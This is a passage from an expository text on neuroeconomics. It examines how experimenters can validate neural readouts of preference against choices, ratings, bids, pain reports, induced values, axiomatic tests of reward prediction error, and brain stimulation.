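With three measures of the same preference, an experimenter can estimate how accurate each one is without observing the preference. Suppose each snack has a neural readout, a rating and a choice score, such as how often the woman picked it. Let *n*, *g* and *c* be the correlations of these three measures with her underlying preference, so that 1 means perfect accuracy. If their errors are independent, then

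r(neural, choice) = *n* × *c*

r(neural, rating) = *n* × *g*

r(choice, rating) = *c* × *g*

Multiplying the first two gives *n*² × *c* × *g*, and dividing by the third leaves

*n*² = r(neural, choice) × r(neural, rating) / r(choice, rating)

Suppose the readout correlates at 0.63 with the choices and 0.72 with the ratings, and the choices and ratings correlate at 0.56. Then *n*² = 0.63 × 0.72 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the readout's accuracy is 0.90. The same formula gives 0.70 for the choices and 0.80 for the ratings, so the readout is more accurate than either. Nutrition researchers use this formula, which they call the method of triads, to check diet questionnaires against food diaries and blood tests.

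Now suppose the decoder was trained on these choices as labels and learned some of their errors, such as a bias toward bright packets. Its true accuracy is still 0.90 and its correlation with the ratings is still 0.72, but its correlation with the choices rises to 0.75. The formula now gives *n*² = 0.75 × 0.72 / 0.56 ≈ 0.96, or an estimated accuracy of about 0.98. The estimate is too high because the readout and the choices share errors. A correlation of 0.39 between their errors is enough to produce this result.

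The estimate can even rise while the readout gets worse:

| Decoder | Readout and choice | Readout and rating | Choice and rating | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shares errors with the choices | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Shares errors and is less accurate | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

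An estimate above 1 would reveal the problem, since no correlation can exceed 1. But in the second row, the estimate would be above 1 only if the correlation between readout and choice were above 0.78.

A fourth measure provides a better check. Suppose the experimenters also record how hard the woman squeezes a handgrip to get each snack. If this effort has an accuracy of 0.60 and independent errors, its correlation is 0.54 with the readout and 0.48 with the ratings. Using effort in place of choice gives *n*² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so the estimate returns to 0.90. The gap between 0.98 and 0.90 shows that some of the errors are not independent.

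The correlations don't show which measures share an error. They would be the same if the readout's accuracy really were 0.98 and the ratings and effort shared an error. The experimenters have reason to suspect the choices only because they know the decoder was trained on them. A simple precaution is to train the decoder on one kind of behaviour and leave that kind out of the formula.

### How well behavioural measures agree

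Errors shared by choices, ratings and bids also distort the formula. If a woman both chooses nuts and rates them highly because she wants to look healthy, r(choice, rating) goes up and the formula underestimates how well the readout measures value.

Different measures of value often agree well, as choices and ratings did in Smith and colleagues' snack experiment. But some disagreements run consistently in one direction. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest win and one with a lower chance of a bigger win. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little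 for the odds. A decoder trained on the prices would rank these gambles differently from one trained on the choices, however accurate the recordings were.

Two measures of value can also differ systematically even when they are highly correlated. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, had 27 people bid up to 4 dollars to avoid eating each of 50 unpleasant foods, including pigs' feet and canned oysters. They first bid on all 50 while imagining that they might have to eat the food. They then bid again knowing that one trial would count, and that they would have to eat two or three spoonfuls if they had bid too little.

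The average imagined and real bids to avoid the foods had a correlation of 0.91, but people bid 1.92 dollars on average when the consequences were real and only 1.63 when they were imaginary. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap, because adding the same amount to every real bid would leave it unchanged. A readout calibrated on the imagined bids could therefore rank the foods almost perfectly and still underestimate what people would pay to avoid them by about 15 per cent. Kang and Camerer suggest that people underestimate their disgust when they only imagine a meal. Everyone made the imagined bids first, so the order may have contributed to the gap, although repeating the task would more likely have made the bids similar.

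For things people want, the gap is usually in the opposite direction. According to *Altruism costs*, it tends to be larger for public goods, such as national parks, than for private ones. But the gap doesn't always appear. *Congruence of BOLD Response across Intertemporal Choice Conditions* (2009) cites behavioural studies in which people discounted delayed rewards about equally whether the rewards were real or imaginary.

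Brain activity also differs between real and hypothetical decisions. Kang, Rangel and colleagues (2011), in *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas*, scanned people while they made both kinds of decision about buying consumer goods. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum tracked the value of the goods in both, but more strongly when the purchase was real. The overlap is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one signal in both settings, but a decoder calibrated on hypothetical purchases would exaggerate the differences between goods when the purchases were real. In the later study of unpleasant foods, activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the real bids but showed no such trend for the imagined ones.

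Even when two methods produce the same values, a decoder trained with one may not work with the other. A paper by Heldmann and colleagues in the collection *Neuroeconomics* (2012) reports that different ways of measuring utility gave similar results but engaged different neural processes.

### Errors shared by brain and behaviour

The formula fails if the readout shares an error with behaviour, which can happen even before anyone trains a decoder. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023) recorded from electrodes in the brains of 20 people with epilepsy as they bid for snacks in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. Although the snacks came up in random order, patients tended to bid more for a snack just after bidding a lot for another. Most of the 35 healthy volunteers who did the task showed the same pattern.

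At some recording sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, activity varied with the value of the snack on the screen, at others with the value of the previous snack, and at a few with both. A decoder trained on bids like these will tend to use the sites that track the previous snack, because that snack helps to predict the bid. If the aim is to measure how much someone likes crisps, the influence of the chocolate that came before them is an error that the readout and the bids will share.

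In another study, *The Good, the Bad, and the Irrelevant* (Scholl, Kolling and colleagues, 2015), participants learned about options whose rewards were randomly either real or hypothetical. Whether the last reward had been real was irrelevant to which option was better, but participants still favoured options that had just given them a real reward. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was related to this bias, so agreement between this activity and choice would be poor evidence that the choices were right.

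### When the brain signal does not match a survey

Economists can't observe choices that show what a clean coastline is worth to people who will never visit it, so they rely on surveys. In a method called contingent valuation, they describe a policy and ask people whether they would pay various amounts for it. Governments use the answers to weigh costs and benefits, and courts use them to assess damage from events such as oil spills, but economists disagree about how far to trust the answers.

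Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, compared such answers with brain activity. They scanned 30 people while they looked at six each of snacks, consumer goods, daily activities and environmental proposals. Afterwards, the participants bid for the snacks, chose between the consumer goods, rated the pleasantness of the activities and answered a survey about the proposals, imagining that they would pay for them through their utility bills.

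Average activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated at 0.88 with average bids for the snacks, but at only 0.34 with the survey values of the proposals. (A figure caption refers to consumer goods instead of snacks, but only the snacks were auctioned.) Participants said they would pay more for the proposals than for the snacks, yet the proposals produced less activity. The difference in activity between the most and least preferred items also varied significantly across the four categories, but not when Khaw and colleagues left out the proposals.

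People gave consistent survey answers when they saw the same question three times. Fifteen of them later bid on the proposals and chose between them, and their survey values correlated moderately with both the bids (0.55) and the choices (0.39). Despite this agreement between the behavioural measures, there was no detectable value signal in the usual brain regions.

The survey may have failed to measure value, or the neural signal may measure value for snacks but not for coastlines. The experiment can't show which, because each category of goods was valued by a different method. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, trait and method changed together. A better design would also use the survey method for snacks and test whether the correlation with brain activity fell.

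The evidence for a difference is also weaker than the gap between 0.88 and 0.34 makes it look. With only six proposals, an observed correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.90, and the two correlations do not differ significantly by an ordinary test. Khaw and colleagues mention other possibilities, including that the signal for the proposals was too weak to detect among familiar goods and that people used different strategies to value them. In 12 participants, the survey values were related to activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control. But Khaw and colleagues had picked these 12 because their brain activity as a whole rose with their survey values, and the researchers advise caution. The study gives no reason to trust either the readout or the survey over the other.

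### Wanting and liking

Two measures may also disagree because they measure different things. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which drives an animal to seek a reward, from liking, which is the pleasure of getting it. Choice and effort are signs of wanting. Berridge uses facial reactions as a sign of liking. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

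In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson describe how rats can stop wanting a reward but still like it. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in rats' nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region. Rats with such damage stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them. Yet when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips, a sign of liking, as much as before. In 2003, Peciña and colleagues found that mice bred to have extra dopamine ran to a sweet reward faster than ordinary mice but did not show more signs of liking it.

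If the same is true of people, agreement between measures can be badly misleading. Choices, bids, effort and a readout from the nucleus accumbens might all agree only because all four measure wanting. Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction makes people want a drug more and more without liking it more. A readout that predicted an addict's next dose might therefore be a poor guide to how much he will enjoy it. Adding more measures of wanting would only strengthen the false impression that the readout measures enjoyment.

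Sceptics have questioned whether a rat's facial reactions show pleasure, since rats produce some of them even when most of the brain above the brainstem is disconnected. Berridge replies that in intact animals the reactions vary with hunger and change after drugs are injected into specific forebrain sites, which suggests they are more than reflexes.

A better reply is that the separation is less clean in people. In *Dopamine Modulates the Reward Experiences Elicited by Music* (2019), Ferreri and colleagues found that a drug that increases dopamine raised both volunteers' pleasure in music and what they would pay for it, while a drug that blocks dopamine lowered both. A year later, Korb and colleagues tested 131 volunteers with food and gentle touch. Blocking either dopamine or the brain's opioids reduced the effort people made for food, but only blocking opioids reduced their positive facial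 reactions to rewards they liked. Neither drug changed their ratings of wanting or liking.

The evidence from rodents that wanting and liking can differ is strong enough that researchers shouldn't assume a readout trained on choices also measures enjoyment. But that evidence comes from experiments with drugs, lesions and genetic changes, and a hungry person choosing between familiar snacks probably wants the ones she likes. Experimenters can test whether a readout measures enjoyment by treating wanting and liking as two traits in Campbell and Fiske's sense. If it does, it should agree more closely with her reports of enjoyment while she eats than with her choices.

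### Brain images of pain

Pain researchers have had a similar argument about whether a brain image can replace the self-reports used to validate it. Tor Wager and colleagues published the best-known candidate in 2013, in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. They trained a decoder on scans of people who felt heat on the arm and rated how much it hurt. In new people, it correctly identified 93 per cent of the cases of painful heat and 93 per cent of the cases of painless warmth. Its response fell when people received a strong opioid painkiller.

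Wager and colleagues also tested discriminant validity by showing people who had recently been through a break-up a picture of their former partner. The decoder separated this social pain from physical pain with 85 per cent sensitivity but only 73 per cent specificity, so it misclassified about a quarter of social pain cases as physical pain.

Michael Robinson, Roland Staud and Donald Price argue in *Pain Measurement and Brain Activity* (2013) that brain images cannot replace self-report. Pain is an experience, and researchers identify its signs in the brain by asking people whether they are in pain. If a patient says that she hurts and a scan suggests that she doesn't, it is hard to see why the scan should outweigh her report, since its interpretation relies on other people's reports. In 2017, an international task force led by Karen Davis concluded that nobody should use brain imaging as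 a lie detector for chronic pain.

*The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals* (2016) provides further evidence against relying on such images. Salomons and colleagues scanned two people born without the ability to feel pain and found that pinpricks activated much the same network in their brains as in those of healthy volunteers. This shows that the network can be active without pain. The finding is weaker evidence against the decoder, which relies on a specific pattern of weights within and beyond that network.

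Defenders can reply that the decoder differs from self-report in a systematic way. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer et al., 2018) combined 20 studies with 603 participants. Placebo treatments lowered pain ratings by about two-thirds of a standard deviation but lowered the decoder's output by less than a tenth of one. The opioid had reduced the output substantially. If the decoder only reproduced what people say, its output should have changed with the ratings in both cases. It seems to track the processing of signals from the body, which the opioid reduces and a placebo mostly does not.

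This reply shows that a measure trained on reports can reveal something the reports do not, but it doesn't show that the reports were wrong. If a woman says a placebo has eased her pain, she is probably in less pain, and the unchanged scan suggests only that the relief arose elsewhere in the brain. Similarly, a value readout that stays constant when a choice changes may be measuring one part of preference and missing another.

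The critics' case is stronger for pain than it would be for choice. A patient's sincere report of pain can be wrong because she misremembers or uses the scale oddly, but few people would say that she is mistaken about whether she hurts now. By contrast, a person may pick something she doesn't prefer because it is closer, because she is used to picking it, or because she is in a hurry, so a readout could more plausibly correct a choice than a report of pain.

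### Agreement on what?

Several measures may agree because they all reflect something other than preference. Bernheim called such corroboration circular for this reason. Suppose familiar snacks get higher ratings, more choices and a stronger neural response, whether or not the woman prefers them. The three-measure formula will then count familiarity as part of her preference, and all its estimates will be too high.

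Measures with different sources of error are less likely to agree for some reason other than value. A wish to look healthy may distort ratings, confusion about an auction may distort bids, tiredness affects effort, and head movement affects scans. None of these could easily make all four measures agree. Familiarity, hunger and attention could, so experimenters have to measure those separately. Kang and Camerer, for example, asked participants how familiar and how disgusting they found each food. Real bids were still 20 cents higher than imagined ones after allowing for both, so neither explained the gap.

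Predicted disagreements provide stronger evidence. Suppose the woman first rates unwrapped snacks, and the experimenters then show her 100 pairs. In 40 pairs, picked at random, they put the snack she rated lower in a bright packet. If the packets mislead her and the readout tracks her preference, the readout should match her choices less often in these 40 pairs than in the other 60, but match her earlier ratings equally often in both groups. If the packets also affect the readout, it would keep matching her choices but match her ratings less often in the 40 pairs.

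The experimenters have to state the prediction in advance, because a mismatch is easy to explain away afterwards. If the prediction holds, a critic who thinks the readout and the ratings share something other than preference has to explain why packets don't affect that factor either. The bids that Shih and colleagues collected would allow a similar test without packets. The value of the previous snack was random and influenced the next bid, so a readout of lasting preference should differ from the bids in a predictable direction after a highly valued snack.

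These tests still depend on a judgement about what counts as an error. If the woman likes bright packets and is happy to give up a little flavour for one, her choices were right, and her ratings of the unwrapped snacks did not include the value she places on the packet. The experimenters could ask her whether the packet matters to her, but they would then rely on her answer to interpret the disagreement between her choices and her ratings.

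## Testing with assigned values, axioms and brain stimulation

An experimenter can avoid interpreting the woman's choices by setting what each option is worth to her. Suppose he tells her he will pay 9 dollars for a blue token and 1 dollar for a red one. He then knows before she chooses that the blue token is worth more to her. If she takes the red one by mistake, a readout that ranks the blue one first is still correct. Economists call such values "induced" and often use them in laboratory experiments.

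### Assigned values and the free-rider problem

Krajbich and colleagues (2009) tested a decoder in this way in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*. A public good, such as a security guard for a block of flats, benefits everyone in a group, including those who don't pay for it. If the residents' committee knew how much each resident valued the guard, it could hire him whenever the total exceeded his wages, and charge each resident less than her benefit. But if residents know they will be charged more for reporting a higher value, they have a reason to understate it. If enough residents do this, the committee won't hire the guard, even when his total value to the residents exceeds his wages.

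An ideal payment rule would provide a public good exactly when it is worth its cost, make honest reporting each person's best choice whatever the others do, cover the cost from the group's payments, and leave nobody expecting to lose by taking part. Economists proved in the 1970s that no rule can do all four if it relies only on what people report, so Krajbich and colleagues added a brain scan.

Ten volunteers each played 50 rounds in a scanner. In every round, a volunteer saw how many dollars an abstract public good would be worth to her if her group bought it, either a low value (0 to 2 dollars) or a high one (8 to 10 dollars). She then learned the size of the group (5 to 25 members) and the cost of the good (5 dollars per member), and reported her value as low or high. The group bought the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost.

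The decoder guessed whether her value was low or high from her brain's response to the screen that showed it. If the guess differed from her report, she paid a higher tax. Even an inaccurate decoder can make lying unprofitable. Take a simplified rule with a fixed fine for every mismatch, and a decoder that is right 60 per cent of the time. An honest volunteer pays the fine in 40 per cent of rounds and a liar in 60 per cent, so lying costs an extra fifth of the fine on average. If a lie saves her 1 dollar in tax, any fine above 5 dollars makes honesty the better policy. For a decoder with accuracy *q*, the fine has to exceed

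saving from lying / (2*q* − 1)

At 56 per cent accuracy, the fine needed is about 8.30 dollars. At 50 per cent, no fine is large enough, because honest people and liars pay it equally often.

Honest volunteers pay many undeserved fines under such a rule, but Krajbich and colleagues shared any surplus equally among the group. They calculated that under their rule honesty was everyone's best strategy if the decoder was more than 55 per cent accurate, and that no one would lose on average by taking part if it was more than 60 per cent accurate.

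In an earlier run with 14 people, the decoder had been right 60 per cent of the time (standard error 2 points), and the experimenters told the volunteers this figure. In the main experiment, it was right 56 per cent of the time (standard error 4 points). Volunteers reported high values truthfully in 99.5 per cent of cases and low values in 96.5 per cent. The scheme produced 93 per cent of the benefit possible if everyone's value were known, compared with 23 per cent for the best rule that uses reports alone.

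The 93 per cent shows how honest the volunteers were, not how well the decoder worked. They received no feedback during the experiment, so their honesty depended on how accurate they believed the decoder to be. On average, they guessed 64 per cent. A dummy scanner would have produced the same honesty if they had believed in it as much. The decoder's actual accuracy of 56 per cent is only one and a half standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence that it detected anything. The 60 per cent in the earlier run is much stronger evidence.

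It is also unclear whether the decoder responded to value, to the look of a 9 rather than a 1 on the screen, or to the volunteer's pleasure at a lucky draw. This doesn't matter for setting taxes. Krajbich and colleagues point out that any signal known to carry information about value would do, and suggest pupil size and facial muscle activity. But it does matter for validating a neural measure of value. One test is to attach the values to coloured shapes and swap them halfway through. If the decoder tracks value, its scores for the shapes should switch too, whereas a decoder that recognizes shapes would keep scoring the same shape highly.

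### From assigned values to a person's own

Experimenters cannot assign a woman the value she places on a real security guard. When Caltech announced the study, co-author Antonio Rangel imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway to see whether it was worth the money. That would require a decoder that works for highways. Experimenters could train it on assigned sums of money and assume that the brain values highways on the same scale, but Khaw and colleagues found no detectable value signal for environmental proposals in the regions where activity closely followed bids for snacks. Or they could train it on what people say they would pay for highways, but then the labels would again come from behaviour.

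The volunteers also knew their values and had a motive to hide them. A readout that exposes a lie reveals something the person could have told the experimenter. To correct a mistake, the readout would have to be right about something the person got wrong.

An experimenter could also use assigned values to test whether a readout can be right when a choice is wrong, if he provoked mistakes. He could put the 1-dollar token in a bright packet and the 9-dollar token in a plain one, and give the woman half a second to choose. Whenever she took the bright packet, and so passed up 8 dollars, he could check whether the readout had ranked the plain packet first. If it usually had, he would have direct evidence that a readout can be right when a choice is wrong. He would still have to assume that she cares only about the money in the task, which is reasonable for tokens. Applying the result to snacks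 requires the bigger assumption that bright packets mislead her about snacks in the same way.

### Conditions that hold on any scale of reward

Another approach tests whether a signal has the pattern a theory requires, without needing a known right answer. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, applied it to the theory that dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The theory is based on recordings from thirsty monkeys. At first, a monkey's dopamine cells fired when it received juice. Once it had learned that a tone came before the juice, the cells fired at the tone instead, and their firing dropped if the juice then failed to arrive.

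Researchers cannot observe reward or expectation directly, so they usually assume that reward is proportional to the amount of money or juice and use a model of learning to estimate what the participant expected. They then look for brain activity that correlates with the difference between the two, called the prediction error. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean object that if researchers find no such activity, either the theory or the added assumptions about reward and learning could be wrong. Finding a correlation may not be strong evidence for the theory either. When Caplin and Dean simulated a published experiment, the prediction error followed almost the same path as the reward, so a brain region that tracked only reward would also have correlated with prediction error.

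They borrowed their alternative from the theory of revealed preference, which tests whether choices fit some utility function without assuming which one. Suppose a woman holds a lottery ticket and learns which prize she has won while a scanner records her response. If the response is a prediction error, there must be some way to assign a reward *r* to each prize and each lottery so that

response = *E*(*r*(prize), *r*(lottery))

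where *E* rises with the reward received, falls with the reward expected, and is the same whenever the two are equal. The response must then meet three conditions:

1. If one prize produces a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so in every lottery that offers both.
2. If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries offer.
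3. All prizes that she was certain to get produce the same response, however good or bad they are.

When there are only two prizes, any response that meets these conditions can be written in the form above. With more prizes, Caplin and Dean need further conditions.

Suppose the two prizes are winning 5 dollars and losing 5 dollars. The table shows how three imaginary brain regions would respond if one signalled prediction error, one surprise and one reward.

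| Chance of winning | Outcome | Prediction error | Surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Win | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 25% | Loss | −2.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 75% | Win | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% | Loss | −7.5 | 7.5 | −5 |
| 100% | Win | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0% | Loss | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The surprise region violates condition 1, because it responds more to a win than to a loss when the chance of winning is 25 per cent, but more to a loss when the chance is 75 per cent. It also violates condition 2, because raising the chance of winning reduces its response to a win but increases its response to a loss. The reward region violates condition 3, because it responds differently to a certain win and a certain loss. These results do not depend on measuring reward in dollars. If losing 5 dollars felt three times as bad as winning 5 dollars felt good, the numbers in the prediction error column would change, but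 they would still meet all three conditions.

### Which brain regions pass

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a test of this kind on the nucleus accumbens, which is rich in dopamine. Fourteen volunteers took part, but the researchers excluded two for moving too much. The volunteers started with 100 dollars and played lotteries in which they either won or lost 5 dollars, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of winning. The researchers located the nucleus accumbens by anatomy, so choices did not influence which voxels they used. They then estimated its average response to each combination of lottery and prize, treating all the data as if they came from one person. The responses met all three conditions.

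In *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) found that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the side of the brain, did not, so no version of the prediction error theory can explain it. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that it may instead reflect how salient an outcome is.

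Bodily signals have also failed this test. In *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) applied the first two conditions to skin conductance, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing in people who received highly uncomfortable electric shocks. They combined eight earlier studies, with 264 participants in total, and ran a new one in which the chance of a shock was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. All four measures distinguished a shock from no shock, but none changed steadily with the chance of a shock, as a prediction error would.

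A pass is less conclusive when the recordings are noisy, because Condition 3 requires two responses to be equal and a noisy scanner may miss a real difference between them. Caplin also found that the signal from the nucleus accumbens might combine two signals that differ in timing and size. fMRI measures blood oxygen, not dopamine. A commentary in *Current Biology*, *Neuroeconomics: A Formal Test of Dopamine's Role in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), discusses a later study which found that dopamine itself meets the conditions.

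The conditions do not determine what *r* stands for, which is the main problem for anyone who wants to measure preference. Suppose a brain region compares how sweet a snack is with how sweet the person eating it expected it to be. Its activity would meet all three conditions, with sweetness as *r*, even if that person preferred salty snacks. Caplin and Dean define reward only by its effect on dopamine, much as revealed preference theory defines utility only by its effect on choice. Caplin asks whether these "rewards" are rewards in the ordinary sense, and suggests comparing them with behaviour or with events that are obviously rewarding.

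### Inferring preferences from prediction errors

If a signal meets the conditions, it can rank options without a decoder trained on choices. An experimenter gives the woman a lottery ticket with an even chance of crisps or chocolate and records the signal when she learns which she has won. Her expectation was the same in both cases, so if the signal is larger for chocolate, chocolate has the higher *r*. The experimenter did not use her choices to get this ranking, so he can compare it with them without the risk that a decoder has reproduced errors in her choices.

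In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, a 2022 conference abstract, Bucher, Yan and colleagues planned a comparison of this kind. They set out a theory of what prediction errors in the ventral striatum reveal about a person's preferences and beliefs. A single response is ambiguous, because a strong one can mean that the person valued the prize highly or that she didn't expect to win it. If the response equals the reward minus the expectation, a response of 5 could come from a reward of 8 when she expected 3, or from 20 when she expected 15.

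In one experiment, a wheel of fortune determines whether a participant wins a prize of either 25 or 50 dollars, and she learns the wheel's make-up gradually. At a random moment, the experimenters ask what chance of winning 50 dollars she would find as good as her chance at the wheel's prize. If the wheel's prize is also 50 dollars, her answer shows how likely she thinks she is to win. If it is 25 dollars, her answer also depends on her attitude to risk. In a pilot with 55 people and no scanner, answers closely followed the true chances when the two prizes were the same, but were slightly pessimistic when part of the wheel was hidden.

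Bucher and colleagues were still running the brain scans when they wrote the abstract. They planned to test whether the preferences and beliefs inferred from the ventral striatum were consistent with those revealed by behaviour. This test still judges the neural ranking against choices, but does not derive the ranking from them. Agreement would therefore be better evidence than it is for a decoder trained on choices, although an error that arises before either is measured could still affect both the brain signal and the choices.

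### Axioms with a scale set by choices

Other researchers test neural signals against axioms about choice, using the participant's choices to set the scale. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) took this approach with two monkeys in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*. Under this axiom, if someone ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. This implies that no option is so good that even the smallest chance of it beats everything else.

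The monkeys chose between gambles and sure amounts of juice, usually on different days from the recordings, and their choices showed when they valued the two equally. In one of the recording tasks, the monkeys made no choices and only saw cues that indicated the probability and size of the coming reward. Suppose a monkey likes risk and values an even chance of 0.6 ml or 0.05 ml as much as 0.4 ml for certain. A cell that tracked the average amount of juice would respond equally to the gamble and the sure amount only if the chance of winning the larger amount were about 64 per cent, whereas a cell that tracked the monkey's preferences would do so at 50 per cent. Grabenhorst and colleagues found that the amygdala cells' responses followed the preferences.

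This rules out the average amount of juice as an explanation, but the monkeys' choices were still the standard for judging the neural responses. The axiom on its own would be a weak test, because if a cell fires more for A than for B and more for B than for C, and its response to a gamble rises smoothly with the chance of A, some gamble will always match its response to B. Grabenhorst and colleagues argue that a signal that complies with such axioms physically implements value rather than just correlating with it. But compliance is itself a correlation between firing and the options on offer, and other cells might determine the choice.

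In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (2021), Seak, Volkmann and colleagues used choices in a similar way to test human brain signals. Before being scanned, 24 people each made 504 choices between two combinations of a fatty milkshake and a sugary one. The researchers used these choices to find combinations that a person liked equally, such as 8 ml of the sugary milkshake alone and 4 ml of it with 3 ml of the fatty one. Economists call a line through such combinations an indifference curve. Each person had three curves with five combinations on each, and preferred any combination on a higher curve to any on a lower one.

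In the striatum, the midbrain and the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the BOLD signal rose from one curve to the next but was similar for different combinations on the same curve. A region that responded only to fat or only to sugar would not show this pattern, so the signal seems to combine the two. But any systematic error in the choices carries over into the curves. The fatty milkshake always arrived half a second before the sugary one. If this made people give the fatty one too much weight, the curves would be wrong, and a signal that followed them would still pass the test.

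### Changing brain activity to change choices

None of these tests shows whether the signal helps produce choices. It could be a by-product, like the activity of the neck and jaw muscles that correlated with value. To find out, researchers have to change the brain activity and see whether choices change.

In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (*Nature*, 2020), Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. A weak current raised the value of individual offers, as inferred from the monkeys' choices, and shifted those choices in the predicted direction. A strong current interfered with both valuing and comparing the offers, and made choices more variable. Shi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the offer values encoded in the region are causally linked to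 choice.

Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts value maximization in humans*, found that people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes were more likely than others to make choices that no single ranking of the options could explain. The region therefore seems to matter for consistent choice, but it is less clear how, since damage could disturb the values themselves, the comparison between them, or the attention a person pays to the options. Consistent choices can also be inaccurate, since a person can make a systematic error with perfect consistency.

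These experiments make it unlikely that value signals in the region are mere by-products of choosing. But a signal that causes choices isn't necessarily a better measure of preference than the choices are, because it may also cause mistakes. Suppose a woman chooses the snack she likes less in 20 of 100 pairs. In 10 of those pairs, a bright packet raises the value signal for that snack above the signal for the one she prefers. In the other 10, the signal is higher for the snack she prefers, but she grabs whichever is nearest. A perfect readout of the signal would identify her preferred snack in 90 pairs, and her choices would identify it in 80. If bright packets had caused all 20 mistakes by raising the signal, the readout and her choices would both identify it in 80, and any noise in the recording would make the readout less accurate than her choices. Stimulating the cells could change her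 choices in either case, so such a change can't show whether the signal measures her preferences better than her choices do.

A measure of value can be good even if it doesn't cause choices. A person's smile, for example, may show how much she enjoys a snack without affecting which snack she chooses.

The effect of stimulation on preference is also unclear. Suppose a monkey usually takes juice A over juice B, but takes B when a weak current raises the signal for B. The current may have made the monkey want B for a moment, or misled it about how good B is. In both cases, the monkey chooses B and a readout from the stimulated cells would rank B first. To tell the two apart, experimenters would need another measure, such as how hard the monkey works for more B once it has tasted the juice and the current is off.

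## Testing a readout in new situations

A person may repeatedly make a mistake in one setting but not in another. Suppose a woman chooses between snacks in 100 pairs in the laboratory, and bright packets lead her to take the one she likes less in 20 of them. At home, she chooses from the same pairs in plain boxes and always takes the snack she prefers. Her laboratory choices then predict 80 of her choices at home. If a readout recorded in the laboratory predicts 90 of them, it contains information about her preferences that her laboratory choices don't.

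Defenders of readouts can use out-of-sample prediction to answer the circularity argument. They still score the readout on choices, but the new choices need not contain the errors in its training labels. However, the readout may have picked up something other than preference. Suppose a participant takes familiar brands at home out of habit, even when she would rather have something else. A readout that responds to familiarity could predict those choices better than her laboratory choices do, even though her laboratory choices were closer to what she wanted.

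### How far the test is from the training

Experimenters can test a decoder on new items, in new tasks, on new people, or on what people do outside the lab weeks later. Testing it on new items, such as different snacks, is the smallest change because the person, the task and the day stay the same, as do any systematic errors.

Testing a readout in a new task is a bigger step. The snack experiment did this by predicting choices from brain activity recorded while people were only looking at the snacks. Bernheim had earlier proposed such predictions, assuming that a person's choices have a stable relation to her brain's responses to the options. He expected the approach to have limits, since the predictions might get worse with many options or an unfamiliar product, and brain responses might sometimes match hypothetical choices better than real ones.

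To learn something new, experimenters also have to record the brain signal well before the woman acts. Bernheim imagines a confused graduate student who announces that a single variable predicts which shoppers will buy milk, namely whether they reach for a carton. A signal recorded while the woman's hand is moving towards the crisps would be about as uninformative.

Predicting new people's ratings is harder still, and the snack decoder was badly overconfident when tested on them. But a test on new people can still miss errors that most people share. For example, if bright packets mislead nearly everyone, a decoder trained on 29 people can correctly predict the thirtieth person's mistakes.

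Purchases made weeks later are the test furthest from the laboratory, but they also depend on prices, advertising, habit and what the shop has in stock. If a readout fails to predict them, the readout may measure preference poorly, or the purchases may depend heavily on these other factors.

### Knowing the whole program or only part of it

Some neuroeconomists expect brain data to work better than behavioural data in new situations, because brain data can show how a person decides. Bernheim explains this hope by describing a computer that makes several very different kinds of choice. An observer who has seen only some of these kinds can model them well but has to guess about the rest. If he gets the computer's code, he can work out what it will do in every case.

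This works only if he has the whole program. If he has only the parts that ran during the choices he saw, he can't tell whether the computer will use the same parts for a different kind of choice. Neuroeconomists are much closer to this position, since they understand only parts of how the brain makes simple decisions.

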